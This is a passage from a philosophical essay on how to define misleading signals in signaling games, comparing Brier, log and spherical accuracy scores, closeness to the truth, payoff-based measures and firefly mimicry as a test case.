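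Dunn also offers an analogy with ordinary belief. On a Monday, someone believes that it is Monday or Tuesday, and also believes many false statements of the form "if it is Monday, then X". When he learns that it isn't Tuesday, he comes to believe all the false Xs. Lewis and Fallis reply that degrees of belief behave differently. In their example, a person gives a probability of 0.4 to a true statement A, 0.6 to a false statement B, and 0.9 to the false conditional "if A, then B". When she learns A, her probability for B rises to 0.75, but her probability for the conditional falls to 0.75. They don't think she has been misled. But the Brier score for the four combinations of A and B worsens from 1.08 to 1.125, so a defender of that score would not accept the example as neutral.

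### Whether bad priors misdirect good evidence

One could also defend the Brier score by saying that the detective was unlucky. On any strictly proper score, she should have expected the evidence about Harry to make her more accurate. Good evidence is sometimes misleading, and perhaps it was here.

Lewis and Fallis reply that what she should expect is a separate question from what happened, and Dunn agrees. The distinction matters especially for deception, because a signal can mislead on one occasion and still inform on average, as M1 does in System 1.2. The Brier score is strictly proper, but that doesn't show that it measures overall accuracy well. Lewis and Fallis describe a strictly proper score that gives a million times more weight to the proposition that squirrels eat nuts than to any other. Nobody would use it to measure how accurate a person's beliefs are overall.

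They also compare the detective with someone who has really been misled. Suppose a fair coin lands heads five times in a row. An observer who wasn't sure about the coin will now think it more likely to be biased toward heads, and will be less accurate on any reasonable score. The murder case differs in two ways. First, the evidence about Harry could not have turned up if Harry had done it, whereas five heads can occur whatever the coin is like, so they could count against a bias toward tails even if the coin had one. Second, the evidence about Harry is equally likely whether Tom or Dick did it, whereas five heads favor one remaining hypothesis over another.

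Joyce suggested instead that a person's priors "aim" the change that evidence produces. Ruling out a suspect moves her toward the truth if her priors are accurate enough and away from it if they are very inaccurate. Lewis and Fallis agree that the Brier score works this way but see no independent reason to think that accuracy itself does. If it did, a scientist who started with a bad enough opinion could make no progress by ruling out false theories until she had ruled out the last one.

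In the example with rare terrestrial females, M1 is exactly the same evidence as in System 1.1, because terrestrial and amphibious females always send it and aquatic females never do. Only the frequencies of the types have changed. It seems more natural to say that the male's prior was far from the truth and M1 left much of that error in place than to say that M1 misled him. A defender of the Brier score could point out that, on the accuracy view, whether a female misleads already depends on the rest of the population. In the third mating game, an S2 female's M1 stops misleading once enough S2 females send it. But in that game the other females' habits change, and this changes what M1 is evidence for.

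### Ratios and differences

The disagreement may come down to how one measures the effect of evidence on a probability. Lewis and Fallis imagine the probabilities of three states moving from (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995) to (0.002, 0.998, 0), where the first state is true. They argue that probabilities represent relative confidence, so one should compare the factors by which they grow. The first two probabilities both almost exactly double, so the evidence is neutral between those two states. It looks misleading only if one compares absolute gains, because the true state gains 0.001 while the false one gains almost 0.5.

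Park replies that one could compare the differences instead. On Lewis and Fallis's approach, probabilities don't become less accurate if the true state's probability grows by at least as large a factor as any other. Park's alternative says the same with "amount" in place of "factor". When the detective rules out Harry, Tom's probability grows by 0.11 and Dick's by 0.32, so the alternative principle does not imply that she has become more accurate. Park works out which scores satisfy each principle:

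| Score | Factors | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Log | yes | yes |
| Brier | no | yes |
| Spherical | yes | no |
| Symmetric log | no | yes |
| Symmetric Brier | no | yes |
| Symmetric spherical | no | no |

The spherical score fails the second test when the first state is true and the probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0). The true state and the remaining false one each gain 0.05, yet the score worsens slightly, from 0.047 to 0.051. Of the six scores, only the log score passes both tests.

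Park argues that factors give the wrong result when one hypothesis is much more specific than another. Someone draws a card from an ordinary deck, and you hold a ticket in a lottery that will go ahead only if the card is a heart. There are four possibilities: a heart and a winning ticket, a heart and a losing ticket, a diamond, and a black card. Learning that the card isn't black doubles the probability of each remaining possibility, including the first, which is true. Measured by factors, the evidence supports "a heart and a winning ticket" as strongly as it supports "a diamond". Park finds this counterintuitive because the first hypothesis includes a further claim about the lottery, which the card's color seems to support only a little.

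If the ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning, your Brier score worsens from 1.37 to 1.49. If it has a 1 in 2 chance, the score improves from 1.09 to 0.88. The effect switches from worsening to improving the score at a chance of about 0.15. Park counts this in the Brier score's favor because it is sensitive to how informative the true hypothesis is, while any score that satisfies the factor principle must treat the evidence as harmless in every such case.

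But the Brier score depends on the probability of the true hypothesis, and a hypothesis can be improbable without being very detailed. "Tom did it" is no more detailed than "Dick did it", and a terrestrial female is rare but no more specific a hypothesis than an amphibious one. The score worsens in those cases too, so Park's explanation doesn't cover the examples that are a problem for a definition of deception.

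There is also a reason to prefer factors in a signaling game. A measure of the effect of evidence should leave out the effect of the prior. One test of this is that the order in which evidence arrives shouldn't matter, and Park shows that factors and amounts both pass it. But he notes that Jeffrey and Wagner used further conditions to argue for a third measure, the Bayes factor, which is the new odds between two hypotheses divided by the old odds. The Bayes factor for the true state against a false one is above 1 exactly when the true state's probability has grown by the larger factor. For M1 in System 1.1, the Bayes factor between terrestrial and amphibious females is 1 however common each type is, whereas the amounts are equal only if the two types are equally common.

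Park's other proposal is to weaken the principle behind the use of factors. On the weaker version, evidence supports one hypothesis at least as much as another if two conditions hold: the evidence is at least as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, and its absence is at least as likely if the first is false as if the second is false. In the murder case, the second condition fails for Tom compared with Dick, because the chance that Harry did it is 1/2 if Tom is innocent and 3/4 if Dick is innocent. By this standard, ruling out Harry supports Dick's guilt more than Tom's, even though it leaves the odds between them unchanged.

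The weaker version leads to a principle that Park calls Weak Elimination: ruling out a false state improves accuracy when all the remaining states were equally probable to begin with. Every strictly proper score satisfies it, because the receiver's gain is then the same whichever remaining state is true, and so equals the average gain, which is positive. Weak Elimination covers the original shell game, System 1.1 and the four-type game that Skyrms used against Kant, but not the same games with unequal priors. Anyone who accepts only this principle can therefore reject Skyrms's examples as they stand, but has no general reason to say that ruling out a falsehood never misleads.

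### Elimination in the history of science

The main evidence for Elimination comes from science, where researchers often make progress by ruling out one false theory without yet finding the true one. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson argue in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (2024) that the Brier score gets many such episodes wrong. They chose the probabilities below as plausible for an informed scientist of the time. Each set lists the true hypothesis first, then the false one that survived the experiment, then the false one that the experiment ruled out.

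| Experiment | Hypothesis ruled out | Before | After | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, early 1600s | the liver continuously produces blood | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.67 to 0.50 |
| Semmelweis, 1840s | bad air causes childbed fever | (0.01, 0.19, 0.80) | (0.05, 0.95, 0) | 1.66 to 1.81 |
| Foucault, 1850 | light consists of Newton's particles | (0.04, 0.76, 0.20) | (0.05, 0.95, 0) | 1.54 to 1.81 |
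| Michelson and Morley, 1887 | the Earth moves through a stationary ether | (0.04, 0.48, 0.48) | (0.08, 0.92, 0) | 1.38 to 1.69 |

Michelson and Morley, for example, measured the speed of light in two perpendicular directions and found no difference. This result counted against a stationary ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, but it didn't distinguish between the false theory that the Earth drags the ether along with it and the truth that there is no ether. Few people at the time would have taken the truth seriously, so a scientist who accepted the result became much less accurate by the Brier score.

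In a shorter version of the paper, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson explain why such cases should be common. Scientists sensibly design experiments to distinguish between the theories they find most plausible. Often all of those theories are false, and hardly anyone is considering the true one. Whenever an experiment then rules out one of two leading theories, most of the rejected theory's probability goes to the other, and the Brier score worsens.

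In three of these cases the scientist ends up more than 90% sure of a falsehood, so Dunn could say that she really has become less accurate. Lewis and colleagues reply with a case in which no false hypothesis comes close to certainty. They suppose that in 1999 a scientist gave a probability of 0.45 to the true hypothesis that autism has environmental causes other than the MMR vaccine, 0.50 to the hypothesis that it has no environmental causes, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that the vaccine causes it. Studies then ruled out the vaccine. They report that her Brier score worsens from 0.555 to 0.562, but only because they round her final probabilities to 0.47 and 0.53. Without the rounding, her score improves slightly, to 0.554.

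Their point holds despite this mistake. If the scientist had started at (0.43, 0.52, 0.05), her score would have worsened from 0.598 to 0.599. They also give an example with eleven hypotheses, in which the truth starts at 0.095, nine falsehoods at 0.1 each, and a tenth at 0.005. Ruling out the tenth falsehood worsens the score from 0.90905 to 0.90907, although no remaining falsehood ends up with a probability much above 0.1. These losses are tiny, so the examples show that the change in the Brier score can have the wrong sign even when no falsehood is nearly certain, but they don't show that it can be badly wrong.

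One could also object that science sometimes goes wrong before it reaches the truth. Lewis and colleagues agree, and give the example of Needham and Buffon, who in 1748 boiled gravy in sealed containers and later saw what looked like living things moving in it. They had probably seen dead bacteria jostled by the surrounding molecules. Their experiment supported the false theory that microscopic life arises spontaneously, without ruling out anything false. Foucault's experiment, by contrast, ruled out a false theory and made the true one slightly more probable.

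Lewis and colleagues conclude that either the Brier score doesn't measure accuracy or accuracy isn't all that matters in the pursuit of knowledge. They lean toward the second view. Their theory of scientific progress is compatible with either, but the choice affects the theory of deception that two of them, Fallis and Lewis, proposed. If the Brier score doesn't measure accuracy, Fallis and Lewis can keep their definition of a misleading signal and use a score that satisfies Elimination*. If it does, a signal can leave a receiver less accurate but better informed, and their definition would count that signal as misleading.

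## Near and far errors: when distance from the truth depends on content or on payoffs

In the murder case, "Dick did it" and "Harry did it" are equally far from the truth, but many falsehoods differ in how wrong they are. The solar system has eight planets, and someone who thinks it has seven is less wrong than someone who thinks it has one. Philosophers call this kind of closeness to the truth verisimilitude. The standard scores for mutually exclusive states don't measure it. If one person gives eight planets a probability of 0.1 and seven planets 0.9, and another gives eight planets 0.1 and one planet 0.9, they get the same score.

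Distance from the truth matters for deception because a signal can raise the probability of the true state while moving most of the remaining probability from a near falsehood to a far one.

### A true signal that makes other truths improbable

Dunn constructs such a case from three propositions, A, B and C, all of them true. The states are the eight possible combinations of their truth values.

| State | Before | After learning A |
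|---|---|---|
| A, B and C are true (the true state) | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| A and B are true, C is false | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| A and C are true, B is false | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| Only A is true | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| B and C are true, A is false | 0.80 | 0 |
| The other three states | 0 | 0 |

A starts with a probability of 0.2, so learning it multiplies the probability of every state in which A is true by five, including the true state. But it also moves most of the probability from a state that is wrong only about A to one that is wrong about both B and C, which Dunn calls "a bad trade". The probabilities of B and C each fall from 0.81 to 0.03.

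In an invented example that fits the numbers, a buyer is looking at a used car. A is "it used to be a taxi", B is "the engine is sound" and C is "the brakes are sound". Most private cars on this market are sound and most former taxis are not, but this car is a former taxi in excellent condition. A rival bidder who knows all this truthfully tells the buyer that the car used to be a taxi. The buyer walks away and the rival gets the car cheaply. Did the rival mislead the buyer?

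The log score improves from 5.70 to 4.09 and the spherical score from 0.996 to 0.982, so on those scores the rival made the buyer more accurate. The Brier score worsens from 1.67 to 1.87, as Dunn wants, but it does so because the buyer now puts a probability of 0.95 on one false state. It would worsen just as much if that state were nearly right, so the result does not depend on nearness.

Dunn shows this by changing which state is true. Suppose that A and C are true and B is false. The true state's probability again rises from 0.0033 to 0.0167, so all three scores change exactly as before. But learning A now brings the buyer closer to the truth on two of the three questions, since the probability that B is false rises from 0.19 to 0.97. A score that accounts for nearness should change differently in the two cases.

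### Weighting the propositions that matter

The remedy Dunn proposes is to score propositions separately and give some of them more weight:

weighted score = the sum of λ(X) × s(X) over all propositions X

Here s(X) is a strictly proper penalty for the probability given to X, such as its squared distance from 1 if X is true and from 0 if X is false. The weight λ(X) sets how much X counts. With squared penalties and equal weight on A, B and C alone, the buyer's score worsens from 0.71 to 1.87 in the original case and improves from 1.33 to 0.94 in the altered one.

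Giving every proposition equal weight would not capture how far a false belief is from the truth, as Oddie shows in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* with a question about the weather. It will be hot or cold, and rainy or dry. Suppose it will in fact be hot and rainy. "Hot and dry" seems closer to the truth than "cold and dry", which is wrong on both counts. But the possible answers also include "it will be hot if and only if it is rainy", which "cold and dry" gets right and "hot and dry" gets wrong. Of the fifteen possible answers, someone certain of "hot and dry" is wrong about eight, and so is someone certain of "cold and dry". Someone certain of a false state is wrong about every answer that holds in either that state or the true one but not both, and the number of such answers is the same for every false state.

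So the weights have to favor some propositions, and Dunn lets them depend on the interests of the person who holds the probabilities or of whoever scores them. In his example, a forecaster gives probability 0.1 to "rain and wind", which is true, and 0.3 to each of the other three combinations. She then rules out "no rain and no wind". Her probabilities for rain and for wind each rise from 0.4 to 0.57, so she becomes more accurate if those are the questions that matter. But her probability that rain and wind either both occur or both don't falls from 0.4 to 0.14, so the same evidence makes her less accurate if that question matters most.

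This means that a definition of deception could count the same signal as misleading one receiver and informing another, even when their probabilities are identical. That may be acceptable if the weights come from the receiver's interests, but it would be odd for an animal to count as honest or deceptive depending on which question interests the biologist.

The car buyer's case may not need weights. If he cares only about whether the engine and brakes are both sound, his game has two states, "sound" and "not sound". The rival's remark lowers the probability of "sound" from 0.80 to 0.02, so every standard score worsens and the rival has misled him. This seems right, and it explains why the remark feels misleading although it is true. But the solution is fragile. If former taxis were worth even slightly less to the buyer for some other reason, the states would again have to distinguish them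 from other cars, and the remark would again be informative by the log score.

Weighted scores share the Brier score's problem with concentration. Lewis and Fallis describe a case in which A is true and B and C are false. Someone who is certain of A gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3, and then learns that C is false. Her probability for B rises to 3/4. Her expected number of mistakes about the three propositions, measured against the truth, falls from 1 to 0.75, and her probability for the true state rises from 1/6 to 1/4. Yet her weighted Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.556 to 0.563. A weighted log score improves, from 1.50 to 1.39, so the choice of penalty still matters after one has chosen the weights.

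### Can a proper score respect closeness to the truth?

Oddie argues that no choice of weights will make a proper score respect verisimilitude. He relies on a principle he calls Proximity. According to Proximity, if someone spreads all her probability over several false states, she does not become less accurate by moving it all to the one closest to the truth.

Suppose again that it will be hot and rainy, and that she divides her probability equally between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". Each is wrong on one count. She then becomes certain of "hot and dry", which is no loss according to Proximity. Her probability for "hot" rises from 1/2 to 1, and her probability for "rainy" falls from 1/2 to 0. If s(x) is the penalty for giving a falsehood the probability x, and the score treats truth and falsity alike, her total penalty goes from 2 × s(1/2) to s(0) + s(1). The second total is larger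 on a strictly proper score, and Lewis and Fallis used this inequality to show that such scores violate Elimination.

One could try to avoid this problem by changing the weights. Oddie first considers giving equal weight to propositions whose states have the same pattern of distances from one another, such as "hot" and "rainy". The move above is then harmless only if all the weight is on "hot if and only if rainy" and its negation, since "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" are both wrong about that. But with those weights, someone who divides her probability between "hot and dry" and "cold and dry" loses accuracy by moving it all to "hot and dry", the state closer to the truth. Oddie also proves that weights which increase with a proposition's own closeness to the truth fail if we also require that moving probability from a farther state to a nearer one improves accuracy.

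The theorem covers scores that add up bounded penalties and treat truth and falsity alike. Unbounded penalties, such as logarithmic ones, don't solve the problem, because certainty about a falsehood can receive an infinite penalty however close the falsehood is to the truth. Oddie leaves open whether a score that is not a sum could succeed. The ordinary spherical score is not a sum, and it satisfies Proximity, but only because everyone who gives the truth a probability of 0 gets the maximum penalty of 1. It doesn't penalize near errors less than far ones either.

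Dunn rejects Proximity, like Elimination, because too much probability can end up on one falsehood. Suppose a forecaster gives 1/3 to each of the three false combinations of rain and wind. If she divides her probability equally between the two that are wrong about only rain or only wind, her weighted Brier score improves from 0.89 to 0.50. If she then puts all of it on one of them, her score worsens to 1. On this view, closeness to the truth is one part of accuracy, and a person can be too confident in a falsehood that is close to the truth.

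Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, takes the same side and asks which scores reward closeness to the truth. Suppose two people assign the same probabilities, except that they swap those of two false states, and one state is wrong about everything the other is wrong about and something else too. The person who gives the larger probability to the state nearer the truth should be more accurate. Schoenfield proves that this holds for any score that applies the same penalty rule to each basic proposition and adds the results, if the penalties grow with distance from the truth and treat truth and falsity alike. Many strictly proper scores meet these conditions.

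Schoenfield also shows that we can't require much more of a proper score. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a planetary system has three planets, and an astronomer gives probability 0.8 to there being one and 0.2 to there being five. Suppose we score the claims "at most one", "at most two", "at most three" and "at most four" with squared penalties. If the astronomer moves the 0.2 from five planets to two, which is nearer the truth, the score worsens from 1.36 to 1.64, because all the probability is now on numbers that are too low, whereas before some was on a number that was too high. The score improves with absolute-value penalties, but that score is not proper.

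McCutcheon (2020), in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, answered a question Schoenfield had left open by proving that for every space of possible states, some proper measure values verisimilitude. A measure can therefore be proper and also value closeness to the truth, provided that valuing closeness does not mean letting it outweigh everything else. That condition seems reasonable, since Oddie's principle would require a measure to rate a person as no less accurate when she stops hedging between two equally near mistakes and becomes certain of one.

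Lewis and Fallis answer differently. They accept that learning A can leave someone worse off overall, but they say the loss is in verisimilitude, not accuracy. Elimination concerns only accuracy, and they test it on cases like the murder, where the false hypotheses are equally far from the truth. They take no position on whether a single measure can combine the two. This answer protects their principle but creates a problem for the account of deception. If accuracy and verisimilitude are separate, a signal can make a receiver more accurate while moving him further from the truth in an ordinary sense, and a definition based only on accuracy will not capture that loss.

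### Letting payoffs set the distance

In a signaling game there is another way to decide which errors are near and which are far. The payoffs already say how much each mistake costs the receiver. One can therefore score a posterior by what he loses when he acts on it:

payoff loss = the best payoff available in the true state − the payoff from the act he chooses

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, works out such a score for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, her payoff is −1 with the umbrella and −4 without it. If it stays dry, her payoff is −2 with the umbrella and 0 without it. If x is her probability of rain, her expected payoff is x − 2 with the umbrella and −4x without it, so she takes it when x is above 2/5. Her payoff loss is 3 if she leaves the umbrella and it rains, and 2 if she takes it and it stays dry.

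This score is proper because she always chooses the act that is best by her own probabilities, so she can't expect to do better by acting on someone else's. But it isn't strictly proper, since all probabilities that lead to the same act get the same score. On a dry day, a forecast that moves her probability of rain from 0.39 to 0.41 worsens her score by 2. One that moves it from 0.50 to 0.99 doesn't change her score, so by this test a liar could make her almost certain of rain without misleading her.

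The difficulty disappears if nobody knows in advance which decision she will face. Let q be the probability at which she would switch from one act to the other, and let m(q) say how likely she is to face a decision with that threshold, multiplied by how much is at stake. Levinstein uses a theorem by Schervish to show that her expected loss from giving a claim the probability x is

- if the claim is true, the integral of (1 − q) × m(q) from x to 1;
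- if the claim is false, the integral of q × m(q) from 0 to x.

This score is strictly proper if m(q) is positive almost everywhere, because any change in x then crosses thresholds with positive weight. If m(q) is constant, the formula gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor. If m(q) is 1/(q(1 − q)), which gives most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, it gives the log score. The spherical score gives most weight to thresholds near 1/2. All three scores here are the versions that treat each claim as a separate yes-or-no question.

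A standard score can therefore be read as an average payoff loss over many decisions a receiver might face. This gives the detective's odd Brier scores a practical meaning. If she has to bet on each suspect's guilt separately, at randomly chosen odds, her expected loss is half her Brier score, and ruling out Harry raises that loss from 0.55 to 0.56. Schoenfield uses the same result to defend dividing probability evenly among falsehoods. Giving a falsehood probability x produces an average loss of x²/2, so putting 0.8 on one falsehood produces a loss of 0.32, while putting 0.4 on each of two produces a total loss of only 0.16.

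Levinstein also points out that real decisions rarely fit any of the standard scores exactly. For someone considering fire insurance, it matters a great deal whether the probability that the house will burn down is 0.01 or 0.0001, but hardly at all whether it is one in a million or one in ten million. This is a reason not to worry about the log score's enormous penalties for a firefly that assigns a probability close to zero to a predator, since below some point the exact probability no longer affects what the firefly does.

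### The male's loss in System 1.1

The receiver in a signaling game usually faces one known decision, so the average over many decisions can differ from what he earns. In System 1.1, for example, every standard score improves when an amphibious female sends M1, but the male gets 8 on the beach instead of the 10 he would have got in the water without a signal. Her payoff rises from 2 to 10.

M1 lowers his payoff by 2 because it rules out a useful falsehood. If he were certain that an amphibious female was aquatic, he would still take her to the water and get 10, but if he were certain that she was terrestrial, he would take her to dry land and get 0. In terms of his payoffs, "aquatic" is the nearer error. M1 rules it out and leaves the farther one, much as the rival's remark ruled out the state that was wrong only about the taxi.

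The table shows the payoff test applied to several signals from the mating games. Each entry gives the value without the signal, then the value with it.

| Signal | Probability of the true state | Male's payoff | Female's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1.1: terrestrial female sends M1 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 10 |
| System 1.1: amphibious female sends M1 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 10 to 8 | 2 to 10 |
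| System 1.2: amphibious female sends M1 | 1/3 to 2/9 | 10 to 8 | 2 to 10 |
| System 1.2: amphibious female sends M2 | 1/3 to 7/9 | 10 to 8 | 2 to 10 |
| System 3.3: S2 female sends M1 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 2 to 0 | 2 to 5 |

If misleading a receiver means increasing his payoff loss, the amphibious female in System 1.1 deceives the male. This would partly support Skyrms, who counted her signal as deception, but it would not make the deception universal. When a terrestrial female sends the same signal, M1, she saves the male from a payoff of 0, and averaged over both types, M1 raises his payoff by 3. As with accuracy, no signal can make the male worse off every time if his posterior matches the females' signalling habits.

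There are good reasons not to call the male's loss deception. An invented medical case has the same payoffs for the receiver but no sender with a stake in the outcome. A patient has one of three equally likely infections. Drug A cures the second and third infections completely, drug B cures only the first, and drug C works fairly well against the first and second. The doctor plans to give drug A, but an accurate laboratory test rules out the third infection, so she switches to drug C. The patient in fact has the second infection and would have done better on drug A. This is bad luck, but it would be strange to say that the test misled the doctor, because she had been about to choose correctly partly on the basis of a possibility that was false.

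The fourth row of the table is an even bigger problem for the payoff test. M2 from an amphibious female in System 1.2 isn't misleading even on Skyrms's definition. But a probability of 7/9 is slightly too low to send the male back to the water, where his expected payoff would be 7.8, compared with 8 on the beach. He therefore loses 2, the same as after M1, which makes the truth less probable. Since the payoff test can't distinguish these two signals, it doesn't measure whether the receiver has been misled.

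The payoff test would also bring back the requirement, which Fallis and Lewis dropped, that the receiver must end up worse off, so a lie that left its hearer better off could not count as misleading. The test's result can also change for reasons unrelated to what the signal conveys. If terrestrial and amphibious females stayed equally common but fewer than 3/13 of all females were aquatic, an uninformed male would go to the beach anyway, and M1 would not lower his payoff.

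The amphibious female in System 1.1 seems to manipulate the male without deceiving him, if manipulation means steering someone's choice to one's own advantage and at his expense. The word "sneaky", which Fallis and Lewis use for keeping a receiver uninformed, fits her. This description needs care, though, because the male does better with the signals overall, averaging 8.7 over all three types with them and 6.7 without them.

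In System 3.3, the payoff test picks up a loss that the accuracy test misses. M1 no longer makes the male less accurate, but it still leads him to a place that suits only S1 females. When the female is S2, he loses 2 and she gains 3 as a result, which is a strong reason to look at payoffs as well as probabilities. But the size of his loss doesn't set this case apart, since he also loses 2 in System 1.1, where he goes to a place that works fairly well for both types. The more important difference is that in System 3.3 he does something that would make sense only if the female were S1.

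## Firefly mimicry: misleading compared with what?

Females of the firefly genus Photuris copy the flash that Photinus females use to answer their own males, and they eat the males that come. A male that flies toward the predator's flash is in much the same position as the male in System 3.3, because he does something that makes sense only if the sender is of another type. Skyrms offered this as an obvious case of deception: "I would say that this qualifies as deception, wouldn't you?" By the accuracy test, however, an established mimic does not deceive, and Fallis and Lewis accept that result.

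Their reasoning is the same as in the shell game. Suppose that both kinds of female always flash when a Photinus male is near, and that males' responses have come to reflect this. The flash then rules out the state with no female present and raises the probabilities of the other two states, Photinus female and Photuris female, by the same factor. When a Photuris sends it, the flash therefore makes the true state more probable and rules out a false one. Skyrms himself had observed that one could read the flash as "I am the kind who sends this signal", which is true of every female who sends it.

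Fallis and Lewis think the flash did mislead males when the mimicry began, because it then made a Photinus far more probable than a Photuris. They admit that the later flash still seems deceptive, and they consider two ways to classify it as deceptive. They could say that a signal can mislead without reducing accuracy, but then the empty cup might mislead the passer-by too. Or they could say that a signal can deceive without misleading. They reject both options and conclude that the predator is merely sneaky.

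An example from poker partly supports this conclusion. If a player makes a large bet with every hand, the bet carries no information about her cards, and an opponent who folds to it has not fallen for a bluff. But the firefly's flash does carry information, and the male comes only because some of the females who send it are mates.

### How common the mimicry has to be

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that on a given patch of grass the probability of a receptive Photinus female is 0.10, that of a Photuris is 0.05, and that of neither is 0.85. Photinus females always flash. Photuris females flash with probability r, and nothing else produces the flash. Then

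P(Photuris | flash) = 0.05r / (0.10 + 0.05r) = r / (2 + r)

The table gives the male's inaccuracy when the sender is a Photuris.

| Photuris females that flash | Probability of Photuris | Log, in bits | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before any flash | 0.050 | 4.32 | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.024 | 5.36 | 1.90 | 0.98 |
| 15% | 0.070 | 3.84 | 1.73 | 0.93 |
| 25% | 0.111 | 3.17 | 1.58 | 0.88 |
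| 100% | 0.333 | 1.58 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

On the log score, the flash stops misleading males once Photuris females send it in more than about 10.5% of their encounters. The threshold is about 11.7% on the spherical score and about 21% on the Brier score. At a rate of 15%, then, the females deceive males by the Brier score but not by the other two.

It is hard to believe that deception ends at any of these rates. A Photuris sends the same flash for the same reason at 10% as at 11%, and the male who answers it is eaten either way. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises the same worry by asking whether a predator's flash stops being deceptive once its receivers account for it.

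A defender of the accuracy view can reply that the change at the threshold is gradual. The male loses 0.07 bits at a rate of 10% and gains 0.06 bits at 11%, so the flash misleads him less and less until it no longer misleads him at all. This makes sense for a liar whom people gradually stop believing. But it does not explain why the predator's success should count as deception only below the threshold, when on both sides it depends on the male treating her as a possible mate.

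The problem also depends on how much the male has to lose. Let a mating be worth 1 to him and death be a loss of k. He gains on average by approaching a flash only while r is below 2/k. If k is 1.5, he should approach even when every Photuris flashes. If k is 8, he should stop once more than a quarter of them do. If k is above 19, he should stop before r reaches 10.5%, so any Photuris flash that he still has reason to answer misleads him on all three scores. Fallis and Lewis assume that receivers make their best replies, so they face the awkward result only where a male still gains on average by approaching.

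### Which states the male is judged on

The thresholds also depend on how the states are described. Skyrms and Barrett describe the firefly game with four states instead of three, dividing Photuris females by whether they are ready to eat and Photinus females by whether they are ready to mate. A simpler version keeps the receptive Photinus and the empty grass from the invented example and divides only the Photuris females. Hunting females always flash, and the others never do. If 5% of Photuris females are hunting, the flash raises the probability of a hunting Photuris from 0.0025 to 0.024. The male's log score in that state improves by 3.3 bits, although the same flash counted as misleading in the three-state version.

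| States used in the test | Log | Spherical | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photinus, Photuris or neither | below 10.5% | below 11.7% | below 21% |
| the same, with hunting Photuris as a separate state | never | never | below 16% |
| Photinus or Photuris, with one of them known to be there | below 100% | below 100% | below 100% |
| a mate or no mate | always | always | always |

Each entry gives the rates of mimicry at which a Photuris's flash misleads the male.

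In the second row, each state fixes the signal, so a flash can only rule states out, and on the log and spherical scores it can never mislead. Dividing the states more finely would also remove the misleading signal from System 1.2. If two ninths of the amphibious females always sent M1, one could treat them as a separate type, and M1 would raise the probability of that type whenever one of them sent it. That division looks illegitimate, because the male gets the same payoffs from both groups of amphibious females. Dividing Photuris by hunger, however, fits the male's payoffs better than the coarser description does, because a Photuris who isn't hunting does him no harm.

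The third row starts the game with a female of either genus already present, as Fallis and Lewis's mating games do. The prior is then (2/3, 1/3), and a Photuris's flash misleads the male unless every Photuris flashes, in which case it leaves his probabilities unchanged. In the three-state version, much of the male's gain in accuracy comes from learning that a female is present. At a mimicry rate of 25%, he gains 2.74 bits from learning this, then loses 1.58 bits by shifting toward the wrong genus.

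The last row gives the answer most people want, but it combines a predator and an empty patch of grass into one state. The difference between them is what matters most to a male deciding whether to fly down.

### What the sender could have told him

One can change the baseline instead of the states. Under the wider sense of deception, which includes withholding information, the male's posterior is compared with what he would have known if the sender had been open with him, rather than with his prior. Fallis and Lewis list Fallis himself and the biologist Marc Hauser among supporters of this sense. An open Photuris would leave the male certain that she was a Photuris. Her flash leaves him assigning the truth a probability of at most 1/3, so she deceives him however common the mimicry is.

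This gives the right result for the flash, but a Photuris that waits in the dark without flashing would also count as a deceiver. The predator's imitation of a mate would then play no special part in the deception.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019) uses a narrower comparison, with the probabilities that another available message would have produced. Sobel gives no special standing to the prior or to silence, and silence may deceive if some other message would have served the receiver better. He uses "deceptive" for an effect on beliefs alone and calls a deception that benefits the sender a bluff, so his "deceptive" corresponds to "misleading" in the debate about Skyrms.

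The definition uses an exact relation of closeness to the truth. Let b be the receiver's probabilities after the message that the sender chose, and c his probabilities after some other message. The chosen message is deceptive if, for some such c that gives the true state a positive probability,

b = p × c + (1 − p) × w

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and w is a set of probabilities that gives the true state no probability at all. In other words, b is what one gets by mixing c with something completely wrong.

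When an amphibious female in System 1.2 sends M1, the male's probabilities are (7/9, 2/9, 0). M2 would have made them (2/9, 7/9, 0). The first set is 2/7 of the second plus 5/7 of (1, 0, 0), which is certainty that she is terrestrial, so M1 is deceptive. Sobel calls a message strongly deceptive if the other message would have given the receiver a mixture of his current probabilities and certainty of the truth. M1 is also strongly deceptive. With two states, the two definitions are equivalent, but with more states strong deception is rare, because three sets of probabilities seldom lie on one line.

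Sobel proves that a message is deceptive under this definition exactly when, in going from c to b, the probability of the true state changes by a factor no larger than that of any other state c allows. This condition is closely related to the principle that Lewis and Fallis defended in the dispute over the Brier score, applied in reverse. A deceptive message therefore always does worse than the alternative on the log and spherical scores, but it can do better on the Brier score. For example, if the first state is true, mixing 90% of (0.30, 0.69, 0.01) with 10% of (0, 0, 1) gives (0.27, 0.621, 0.109), and the Brier score improves from 0.97 to 0.93.

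If a Photuris can only flash or stay dark, Sobel's definition does not count her flash as deceptive. Suppose half of the Photuris females flash. The male's probabilities for Photinus, Photuris and neither are (0.8, 0.2, 0) after a flash and (0, 0.03, 0.97) after darkness. Compared with darkness, the flash multiplies the probability of Photuris, the true state, by seven and that of "neither" by zero, so the true state does not have the smallest multiplier. The same holds at lower rates of mimicry, except at the very start, when males still assign no probability to Photuris after a flash.

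Now suppose that the Photuris female could also give the flash of her own genus, and that Photinus males would recognize it. That flash would have correctly identified her to the male, so the imitation is strongly deceptive even if every Photuris uses it. This result matches the common judgment about fireflies, but it depends on a signal she did not send. By this measure, a Photuris with no flash of her own would deceive no males, even though she imitated the same signal and ate the same ones.

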